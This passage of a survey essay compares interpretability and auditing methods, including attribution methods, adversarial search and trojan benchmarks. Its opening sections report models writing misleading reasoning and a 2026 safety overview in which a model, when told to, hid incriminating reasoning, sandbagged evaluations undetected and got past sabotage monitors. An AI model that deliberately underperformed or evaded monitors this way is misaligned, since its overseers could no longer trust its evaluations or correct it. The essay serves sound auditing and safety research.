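*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that a model's written reasoning can be misleading. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a bias added to the prompt. In one version, the right answer in every worked example was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. Across 13 reasoning tasks, these biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote step-by-step arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the bias.

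This experiment itself uses a counterfactual edit, so black-box methods can expose unfaithful reasoning as well as produce it. The researchers knew what to edit, though, because they had added the bias themselves. A model can also leave out a nudge towards option (A) more easily than a long plan, because following the nudge takes no written steps. An agent that has to work through many stages of an unauthorised task may find it harder to leave them out of its written reasoning.

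Some models are harder to monitor than others. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company called the most capable model it had broadly deployed, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks the testers had set. OpenAI found no sign of steganography (hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text) and took this to suggest that the risk of evasion may largely be confined to tasks that need less reasoning. This fits the idea that models have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks.

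OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. This is reassuring about how Astra usually behaves, but less so about the monitor, which is needed most when a model does try to evade it. OpenAI concluded that developers need auditing techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Tomek Korbak, of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote in a post quoted by the technology news site The Stack that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

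The model's design may be part of the problem. Fortune reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, in which activations pass through the same layers repeatedly, and that some of its reasoning steps are therefore not in natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues criticised the original news report for causing undue alarm and said that the company had limited its use of the looped design. Still, a developer can make a model's reasoning less readable by changing the architecture, and an outside auditor has no say in that. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that chain-of-thought monitoring is "so convenient, yet it is also very fragile".

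Counterfactual edits and investigator agents work without a chain of thought. But they depend on the model behaving in tests as it would in use, and a model that underperforms on purpose breaks that assumption.

### Whether looking inside would catch deception more reliably

Supporters of inner methods usually argue that a deceptive model's internal processes should be harder to fake than its answers. They are right that faked answers are a weakness of black-box tests, but they compare those tests with an inner method better than any that exists.

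Existing inner tools have serious weaknesses of their own. They leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and researchers rarely have a known right answer to check their interpretations against. Besides some clean structure, large models seem to contain many special cases and partly learned patterns that no tool describes well. Proving that something is absent is harder still. If researchers understood 99% of a model and found nothing deceptive, the remaining 1% could still contain deception. A very capable model might even learn to arrange its computations so that particular tools cannot read them. For systems far more capable than people, neither inner nor black-box methods seem likely to give something like 99.9% confidence.

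An unreliable inner method can still be useful if it catches some deceptive models that behavioural tests miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and a probe misses 30%. If the misses are independent, using both leaves 6% undetected. If the probe misses every model that the behavioural tests miss, using both still leaves 20% undetected.

Questioning may work less well on a commercial model than on the models researchers build for experiments, because developers put much more effort into shaping what a commercial model says about itself. But a successful behavioural test can produce evidence such as a recording of a model sabotaging a task, which is easier to show to a board or a regulator than a high reading from a probe whose accuracy they can't judge.

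Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott attack inner methods more directly in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They see large networks as complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracing molecules. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but an explanation short enough for a person to use might be a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, a far smaller model would probably do the same job. A usable explanation must therefore leave out rare cases, where the risks often arise.

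This is a good argument against hoping for an explanation that is both short and complete. It is weaker against narrow questions, such as whether a model penalises applicants for their postcode, which can have a one-sentence answer however large the model is. The argument also applies to black-box methods, because an investigator agent's report is just as short and also leaves out rare cases.

The essay's evidence from past projects is more damaging. A 2021 paper described a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when the researchers used a different dataset. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that handled one task, but those parts performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. In 2025, DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing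 results, including doing worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The essay also cites the failures of saliency maps, but saliency maps are an input-attribution method, so their failures are not evidence against inner methods.

The forum post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* makes a similar complaint about usefulness. Its author had never seen anyone in industry use GradCam, which highlights the pixels behind a classifier's decision, but admits that such remarks are based on feeling.

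Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, an inner method in which researchers read and change patterns of activity across many neurons. Their AI Frontiers essay makes a strong case against working upwards from single neurons and circuits, but a much weaker case for relying on outputs alone.

### Letting an optimiser choose the input

An auditor who edits letters has to think of each edit, whereas an adversarial method uses an algorithm to search for inputs that make the model fail. This is easiest to see with image classifiers, because a small change to a pixel is easy to define and people can look at the result.

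The researcher first picks a quantity a(x) that depends on the image x, such as one neuron's activation or the score for the class "goose". She starts from random noise or a photograph, computes the gradient of a with respect to every pixel, and moves each pixel slightly in the direction that raises a:

```
x ← x + η · ∇ₓ a(x)
```

Here η is a small step size. Unlike training, this procedure changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. After many steps, the image excites the neuron or changes the predicted class, and the researcher looks at it to see what the network responds to. Making such images is called feature synthesis.

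On the loan network, a search that maximises h2 ends at i = 1 and p = 1 with any value of d, which shows that h2 responds to high income inside the district. A search for a change that flips the decision can fail. At (1,0,0), the gradient of the score is 1 for income, −1 for debt and 0 for postcode, because h2 is off there. A search that follows the gradient would therefore lower the income or raise the debt and leave the postcode unchanged. Even if p can take values between 0 and 1, the score stays at 0.5 until p reaches 0.5 and falls below zero only after p passes 0.625. Trying all three changes finds the postcode rule, and so does a gradient search from the refused applicant (1,0,1), where the gradient for postcode is −4. This is one reason to run a search from many starting points.

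An unrestricted search for an image that strongly activates a network often produces a pattern that means nothing to a person. Researchers therefore restrict the search, for example by requiring the image to keep activating the network strongly when shifted or rotated, or by building it with a generator trained on real photographs. These restrictions make the result easier to interpret, but they also reflect the researchers' guesses about what a meaningful image looks like.

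### Features that people cannot see

The seemingly meaningless patterns may reflect something real in the data. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too small to see, that makes a model give a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many of these examples exploit real patterns in the data that people do not perceive. Many researchers had previously treated them as quirks of high-dimensional inputs or of limited training data.

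In their framework, a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an adversary has made the worst allowed change δ:

```
useful:           E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,               with ρ > 0
robustly useful:  E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ,   with γ > 0
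```

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. For example, suppose each of 10,000 pixels averages +0.01 in pictures of cats and −0.01 in pictures of dogs, with independent random variation of about 1. Nobody could see the difference, but averaging over all the pixels shrinks the variation to 0.01, so the sign of the average gives the right label about 84% of the time. An adversary who subtracts 0.02 from every pixel of a cat picture, and adds it to every pixel of a dog picture, reduces the accuracy to 16%. After scaling, the feature's correlation with the label goes from 0.71 to −0.71.

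To test whether real classifiers use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built two training sets that look mislabelled. For each image, they chose a different class as the target, changed the pixels imperceptibly until a standard classifier assigned the image to that class, and gave it the target's label. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", with only the invisible change supporting that label. They chose the targets at random for one set, while for the other they gave every image of a given class the same target, so the visible features were consistently paired with the wrong label. They then trained new classifiers on these images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

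| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| One fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The fixed-target result is the most striking, because a classifier that had learned only the visible features would have done worse than guessing on unaltered images. The invisible changes must therefore have carried information that also holds for those images.

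They also built a training set in the opposite direction. They changed the pixels of unrelated images until each one produced nearly the same activations in an adversarially trained network as an original training image did. This kept mainly the features that network used. Ordinary training on the new images produced a classifier with good accuracy on both normal and adversarial inputs.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, we can't expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. This applies to inner methods as much as to any others, since a neuron that seems to respond to dog snouts may also respond to a pattern people can't see. Adversarial search can at least reveal that such a pattern exists.

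Later work disputes what the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, there may be more hope of explaining models in human terms than the 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues suggests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful, arguing that features as useful as natural ones should also be enough for learning good representations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) identifies a separate class of adversarial examples, "adversarial bugs", which do not directly use non-robust features and seem to be blind spots of one particular set of weights. The 2019 paper had allowed for this possibility.

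A single adversarial example therefore does not show what a network has learned from its data. It is useful to check whether the example also fools other networks. Ilyas and colleagues tried five architectures and found that those that learned most from a given network's altered images were also fooled most often by its adversarial examples. An example that fools only one network is more likely to be a bug in that network.

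### Four links between robustness and interpretability

Räuker and colleagues find four links between robustness research and interpretability research. The first is evidence that more interpretable networks resist adversaries better. Several teams have trained networks with a penalty on the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which keeps small changes in pixels from having a large effect on the output.

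Conversely, adversarially trained networks tend to be easier to interpret. Ilyas and colleagues partly explain this with a simple model in which the data form two overlapping clouds, one for each class. Robust training aligns the classifier's gradient more closely with the direction between the clouds' centres, so the gradient looks more like the actual difference between the classes. This training can also reduce accuracy, because the classifier gives up features that are predictive but fragile.

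The two remaining links are more useful for judging methods. Researchers can use an interpretability tool to design adversarial examples, which are a hard test of the interpretation. For example, someone who claims that a group of neurons treats stripes as evidence for a spatula can paste stripes into a photograph and see whether the classifier changes its answer. Räuker and colleagues complain that the field often mistakes hypotheses for conclusions, and a successful attack confirms a prediction made from the hypothesis. Adversarial examples can also serve as interpretability tools, for instance by recovering the trigger of a trojan.

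### Planted flaws as a test

The last link led to one of the few tests that measure whether interpretability tools help people. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and asked whether various tools would help people find them. They altered a small share of the training images, four trojans to each of three types:

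| Type of trojan | Example | Training images altered, per trojan | How often the trojans worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji pasted into any picture makes it a "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style | Any picture redrawn in the style of jaguar fur becomes a "vizsla", a breed of dog | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | Any photograph that happens to contain a fork becomes a "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

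The network's accuracy on clean images dropped by 2.9 percentage points. A standard test set contains no emoji patches, so it would not have revealed the trojans. In this way they resemble real flaws that appear only in unusual conditions, but the researchers knew in advance what the trojans were.

The researchers first tested 16 input attribution tools on images that already contained a patch trigger, which a real investigator would rarely have. They measured how well each tool's map matched the location of the patch. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the classifier. Most of the tools struggled to beat it. Only occlusion did so consistently, though five others, including LIME and plain gradient saliency, did somewhat better than the edge detector on average. The researchers warn that occlusion is known to have trouble with very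 small features, very large ones and sets of features.

Nine feature synthesis tools, seven from earlier work and two new, then had to construct the trigger without any example of it. One hundred people saw the images from each tool, and another hundred saw the images from all nine. For each trojan, they chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time. The best were two versions of robust feature-level adversaries, which adjust an image generator until its pictures fool the classifier, and SNAFUE, a new method that searches for natural images with the same effect. People who saw the images from all nine tools did best overall, though the advantage was not statistically significant. None of the tools worked for the style trojans.

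Casper and colleagues applied the same visualisation techniques to the output neuron of the target class and to ten neurons inside the network that strongly influenced it. The images for the inner neurons helped people less. They suggest that the network recognises a trigger through patterns across many neurons, and that studying several neurons individually brings in features unrelated to the trigger. At least for this task, visualising what drives the whole network towards an answer was more useful than visualising what activates single neurons inside it.

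These results favour adversarial methods, but they do not show what an auditor could do with queries alone, because the synthesis tools use gradients and SNAFUE also reads the classifier's activations. The survey's design, with 12 trojans and multiple-choice questions, may have affected the scores. Networks also tend to learn trojans as very strong associations, so real flaws may be harder to find.

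*The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) continued the benchmark with 16 trojans, four of which the organisers kept secret until afterwards. A modified version of robust feature-level adversaries set a new record. The organisers describe trojan benchmarks as a basic sanity check, which seems right. A tool that cannot find a strong planted flaw is unlikely to find a weak natural one, but finding planted flaws doesn't guarantee that a tool will find natural ones.

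The scoring may also be too strict. *DeBackdoor* (2025) compared the triggers its search recovered with the ones the attackers had chosen, using 125 trojaned models for each of four datasets. The recovered textures were closer to the planted ones than random textures were, but still very different, yet they usually fooled the models more often than the planted ones did. Planting one trigger had apparently made the models vulnerable to a range of triggers. In a survey that asks people to name the planted trigger, a tool that finds one of the others would score badly, even though it had found a real way to break the model.

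SNAFUE offers some evidence about flaws that nobody planted. It creates ten synthetic patches that fool a classifier, searches about 265,000 natural image patches for those that produce the most similar activations, then tests the best 300 on the classifier. Without human help, it found working natural patches for all nine attacks of this type that earlier researchers had designed by hand. It also found that adding a cat to a picture of an envelope can make the classifier call it a carton, and that adding a child can turn a tandem bicycle into a tricycle. Casper and colleagues attribute such cases to biases in the training data. In other cases, the network seemed to treat unrelated things as equivalent, such as black-and-white birds and killer whales.

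The method did much worse when the two classes had little in common. Prompted by the problem of cars failing to detect pedestrians, the researchers looked for natural patches that would make the classifier mistake clothing for traffic-related objects such as fire engines and street signs. Only one of 1,000 patches caused this mistake in at least half of the images. The researchers could not tell whether this was a limitation of SNAFUE or whether natural patches rarely cause such mistakes.

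## The case for explaining single decisions by their inputs

Adversarial searches look for weaknesses in a whole model, but someone whose loan application was rejected wants to know which parts of it counted against her in that one decision, and how much. Similarly, a doctor whose software finds signs of disease in a scan wants to know which part of the image led to that result. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest that knowing this could help the doctor understand the model's strengths and weaknesses and compensate for them.

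Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the idea that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A deep network is too complicated to serve as its own explanation, so they look for a simpler model that matches it on the decision being explained. Input attribution does this by giving each input a number, and the hard part is deciding what the numbers should mean. People can use it on models that nobody has reverse-engineered, and they can read the result without knowing what a neuron is.

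### Gradients

The simplest attribution method is gradient saliency, which uses the gradient of the model's score f(x) with respect to each feature:

```
saliency_i(x) = ∂f(x) / ∂x_i
```

On the loan network, the gradients for the approved applicant and her neighbour inside the district are:

| Applicant | Decision | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | approve | 1 | −1 | 0 |
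| (1,0,1) | refuse | −3 | −1 | −4 |

For the refused applicant, postcode has the largest gradient, which is a good answer to her question. The gradient of −3 for income is correct but less helpful. A slightly lower income would raise her score, because it would reduce both h1 and h2, and h2 counts four times as much. But no level of income would get her the loan, since the score of a debt-free applicant in the district never rises above 0.

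For the approved applicant, the gradient misses the effect of postcode, as it did in the adversarial search. Sundararajan and colleagues give a simpler example of the same problem, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only input that could have raised the output. To rule this out, they propose an axiom called sensitivity, which requires that if two inputs differ in one feature and get different outputs, that feature receives a nonzero attribution.

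### Integrated gradients

To satisfy this axiom, Sundararajan and colleagues compare the input x with a baseline x′, a neutral input that stands for the absence of the features. For images they suggest a black picture. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients on the way:

```
IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα,   for α from 0 to 1
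```

On the path from the baseline (0,0,0) to the refused applicant (1,0,1), income and postcode rise together from 0 to 1, while debt stays at 0. The neuron h1 switches on halfway along the path and h2 switches on at three quarters. The gradient for income is therefore 1 during the third quarter, which contributes 0.25, and −3 during the last quarter, which contributes −0.75. Income gets a total attribution of −0.5. Postcode has an effect only in the last quarter, where its gradient is −4, so it gets −1. Debt gets 0.

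These numbers add up to −1.5, the difference between her score and the baseline's score of 0. This property, called completeness, is what gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). Integrated gradients also satisfy implementation invariance, which requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. The method also takes little compute, needing only 20 to 300 gradient calculations according to Sundararajan and colleagues.

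### LIME and Shapley values

LIME doesn't need gradients. It treats each feature as present (z_i = 1, the applicant's own value) or absent (z_i = 0, a replacement value), queries the model on many combinations, and fits a linear formula g to the answers:

```
g(z) = φ_0 + φ_1·z_1 + … + φ_M·z_M
choose g to minimise   Σ π(z) · [f(h(z)) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)
```

Here h(z) turns a combination back into a real input, π(z) gives more weight to combinations that resemble the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated formulas. The coefficients φ are the attributions. For images, the features are usually patches of neighbouring pixels.

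When the refused applicant's inputs are replaced with values from (0,0,0), only income and postcode can change. The score is 0 with neither of her own values, 0.5 with only her income, 0 with only her postcode and −1.5 with both. If all four combinations count equally and there is no penalty, the best linear formula is 0.5 − 0.5·(income) − 1·(postcode). This formula gives the applicant −1, but her real score is −1.5.

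Lundberg and Lee wanted to rule out such mismatches. They ask for three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the formula gives exactly the model's output for the input it explains.
- **Missingness:** an absent feature gets an attribution of 0.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's attribution does not fall.

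They show that only one set of attributions has all three properties. These are the Shapley values, which game theorists had developed for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together:

```
φ_i = Σ over S without i of   |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!  ·  [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]
```

M is the number of features, S is a set of features already present, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are present. The formula is equivalent to adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change each one makes. If the refused applicant's income comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 0.5, and then postcode lowers it by 2. If postcode comes first, it changes nothing, and then income lowers the score by 1.5. The averages are −0.5 for income and −1 for postcode, the same as with integrated gradients.

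Lundberg and Lee call this approach SHAP. With many features there are too many combinations to try, so in practice SHAP estimates the values from a sample. Lundberg and Lee also found weights for LIME that make its fit produce Shapley values. In their user studies, SHAP agreed with people's intuitions better than several other methods did, although an intuitive explanation can still be wrong about the model.

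Integrated gradients and Shapley values sometimes give different answers. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with an input of (1,3) and a baseline of (0,0). Integrated gradients attribute the whole output of 1 to the first number, while Shapley values attribute half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

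### The baseline changes the answer

For the approved applicant (1,0,0), with (0,0,0) as the baseline, both methods give income 0.5 and the other two features 0. Her postcode is the same as the baseline's, so it cannot receive any credit. If she concluded that her address did not matter, she would be wrong. Her Shapley values look quite different with other baselines:

| Baseline | Income | Debt | Postcode | Total |
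|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The refused applicant (1,0,1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All eight applicants, equally weighted | −0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

In the last row, income gets a slightly negative attribution even though the bank would have refused her without it. High-income applicants score −0.75 on average because of the district rule, while low-income applicants all score 0, so knowing only that an applicant has a high income lowers the expected score. All three rows are correct answers to different questions.

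The uniqueness of Shapley values does not settle which row to use. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) states the result for a given model and a given rule for turning a set of present features into an input, so someone still has to choose the rule. Replacing an absent feature with values from other applicants can create people who could not exist. The alternative, averaging over people who share the present features, can give a nonzero attribution to a feature the model ignores. For example, if postcode predicted income, it would get some of the credit for income even in a bank model that never used postcode. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent. The survey concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions, and proposes that researchers report their assumptions alongside the results.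 It also cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Maps that survive the loss of the model

Saliency maps of photographs can look convincing because they highlight the object that a person would have picked out. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the maps depend on what the model has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random numbers in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output. After each step they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals, since a map that explains what the network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced.

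They also trained networks on two image datasets with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. They then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradient for each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Combines the patterns in the last convolutional layer, weighted by their average gradients | Passed |
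| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, but with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Failed |
| Integrated gradients; gradient × input | Gradients multiplied by pixel values, or by their difference from the baseline | Mixed |

In the mixed cases, the signs of the attributions changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but people could still make out the bird in the picture. The loan network shows why. Gradient × input gives the refused applicant −3 for income, 0 for debt and −4 for postcode. Debt gets 0 whatever the network's weights are, because her debt is 0. Similarly, in a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel is 0, so the digit stands out even when the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues also found that some maps look very like the output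 of an edge detector. Most attribution tools later struggled to beat an edge detector at locating trojan triggers.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task and the data. In its experiments, each image contained more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and different networks learned to name different objects. Gradient saliency and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from a random network's. The original test may therefore have underrated guided backpropagation, because a good map and a mere outline of the object can look much the same when a single object dominates a photograph.

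Maps can also vary between models that perform equally well. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, trained models on the same data and task but with different random seeds. The correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52. The study relates this to implementation invariance, but two accurate networks need not compute the same function, so the maps may differ because the networks compute different functions. Either way, a doctor shouldn't treat one network's map as a discovery about the heart. The maps are also vague. If one highlights the T-wave, part of the heartbeat's trace, the network may have responded to its height, shape or timing.

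### A theorem about SHAP and integrated gradients

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. For example, *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* uses Shapley values to explain predictions of surgical risk, and takes a positive value to mean that the feature generally increases the predicted risk. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

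Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Two models with a single input x show how the proof works:

```
model A:   f(x) = x
model B:   f(x) = 3x       if x ≤ 0.5
           f(x) = 2 − x    if x > 0.5
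```

Suppose models A and B both output 1 at the input x = 1 and 0 at the baseline x = 0. Completeness then forces an attribution of 1 for both. But raising x slightly above 1 increases A's output and decreases B's, so someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell which model she has. Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this by showing how to construct a model with any combination of attribution value and behaviour near the input.

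They make two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary in an interval around the input, and that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include any behaviour the user wants to test for near the input, joined to simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

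The theorem then treats the user's question as a statistical test between two hypotheses, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". Specificity is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the worst possible model. For every test that uses only the attributions,

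```
specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity
```

A coin flip, with both at 0.5, already reaches this limit.

The approved applicant's postcode decides the outcome despite having an attribution of 0, so inferring from the 0 that it has no effect would be the kind of mistake the theorem is about. Her case doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, though, because the loan network's inputs are only ever 0 or 1 and her postcode equals the baseline's. Bilodeau and colleagues found the same inference in a study of clinical trials, where researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on a treatment's estimated benefit.

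*Local Additive Feature Attribution* misleadingly summarises the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. SHAP and integrated gradients do satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem shows that methods that satisfy both cannot answer questions about local changes.

A worst-case result might not matter if training rarely produced the bad cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and chose 20 examples from each dataset. They tested whether each method's attributions could be used to predict if increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output more, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the true answers by changing the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random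 guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing, but this is less worrying because each feature was a single pixel and people usually ask about whole regions.

### What attributions can still do

One reply is that users should choose the baseline to fit their question. The refused applicant may want to know why the bank turned her down when it accepted someone with the same finances. The right baseline is then the approved applicant (1,0,0). Only postcode differs, so completeness gives it −2 and everything else 0. This answer is clear, but changing her postcode and running the model again gives the same result, so the attribution method adds nothing to the counterfactual edit.

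Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test, in which users define the question precisely and then query the model until they have the answer. In their example, an investigator wants to know whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark. Under an assumption about how fast the output can change, about 20,000 queries give a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features tested together.

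Testers could save work by using attributions to choose which features to try first. *Addressing biases and limitations in feature attribution for circRNA modification profiling*, a biology paper, similarly accepts that SHAP values depend on the baseline and calls for validation beyond the attributions. Relying on one list of attributions is risky. With (0,0,0) as the baseline, the approved applicant's list would not include postcode, so comparing several baselines would have helped.

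Direct tests on realistic inputs are also harder to fool. Sengupta and colleagues describe an attack in which a model based its decisions on a sensitive attribute, such as race, while SHAP attributed them to a more innocuous one, such as age. This works because SHAP queries the model on artificial combinations of features, and a model can behave differently on those than on data from real people.

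Users can also restrict themselves to local claims. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly identifies whether an output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. Gradient methods also did well in Pando, which compared several families of methods on the same models. But a loan applicant either lives in a district or doesn't, so she can't make a small change to that feature, and the gradient at (1,0,0) gives the wrong answer for her.

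*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests giving attributions to groups of features. It proves that single-feature attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that grouped attributions can succeed. On the loan network, the refused applicant's score splits into 0.5 for income and debt together (through h1) and −2 for income and postcode together (through h2). This explains her refusal better than −0.5 for income and −1 for postcode, because it shows that the postcode counts against people with high incomes. Finding the right groups in a large model is difficult.

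Even an attribution that is faithful to the model can mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. Suppose one sensor measures a sign of disease plus background noise, and another measures only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second sensor gets a nonzero attribution although it has no connection with the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients among the methods that assign importance to suppressors. That attribution is correct for an auditor who wants to know what the model uses, but a doctor might take it to mean that the second sensor detects disease.

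### Attribution for language models

Researchers now use the same mathematics to score the internal parts of language models. Activation patching needs a new run for every component it tests, which is slow in a large model, so researchers often estimate the effect with a gradient instead. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, propose a third version, relevance patching:

```
activation patching:    L(run with n replaced) − L(original run)
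attribution patching:   (n_patch − n_original) · ∂L/∂n
relevance patching:     (n_patch − n_original) · ρ
```

L is a measure of the output, n is the component's activation and ρ is a coefficient that replaces the gradient. On the loan network, replacing the refused applicant's h2 of 0.5 with the approved applicant's 0 raises the score by 2. The gradient estimate is (0 − 0.5) × (−4) = 2, which is exact because the score is a linear function of h2. The estimate can fail in the input layer. Changing the approved applicant's postcode lowers her score by 2, but the gradient there is 0, so the estimate is also 0. In a deep network, most components have many nonlinear steps between them and the output.

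The coefficient ρ comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older input attribution method. This method passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the components that produced it, using rules meant to keep the total constant. Suppose a layer multiplies 3 by 4. Gradient × value assigns 12 to each number, which adds up to 24, twice the product, so the rule for such layers halves each amount to 6. Other rules treat attention weights as constants, which makes the calculation through an attention head linear.

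Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP's estimates with activation patching on eight language models, using 100 pairs of prompts like "Then, Bob and Anne went to the shop. Bob gave a book to", which a model should complete with "Anne". RelP consistently matched activation patching more closely than attribution patching did. Some of the largest gains were for the outputs of the MLP layers, the blocks of neurons between attention layers. For these layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. On a different task, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less computation. The tasks are short and simple, and they test how well RelP approximates patching, not whether patching explains the model.

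RelP explains components, so it is an inner method, even though its main technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, comes from input attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues earlier criticised that technique because it can give different attributions to networks that compute the same function. This is a fault when an applicant asks about her loan, but it is less serious for RelP, which is supposed to describe how a particular network works.

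An outside auditor of a commercial language model usually has no access to its gradients. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a method that needs only the model's answers and a separate way to measure similarity between texts. It replaces a token in the prompt with others of similar meaning, samples many answers to the original and changed prompts, and tests whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. In one example, a model's legal advice depended on the name of the person asking, which should have been irrelevant. The paper illustrates the method and checks its settings but does not test it on a benchmark with known right answers, so it is hard to tell how often the method misses a token that matters.

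For a bank's language model, the auditor could run this method on an application letter and get an importance score for every word. For a 300-token letter, with five replacements per token and 20 answers per version, she would need about 30,000 answers. The replacements are deliberately small changes, so the method has the same weakness as the gradient. If the closest substitutes for the applicant's postcode are all on its side of the district's boundary, the decisions will stay the same and the postcode will look unimportant.

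## The case for building models from readable concepts and rules

Attribution methods explain a model after it is trained. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should instead choose models that need no separate explanation.

### Why Rudin distrusts explanations

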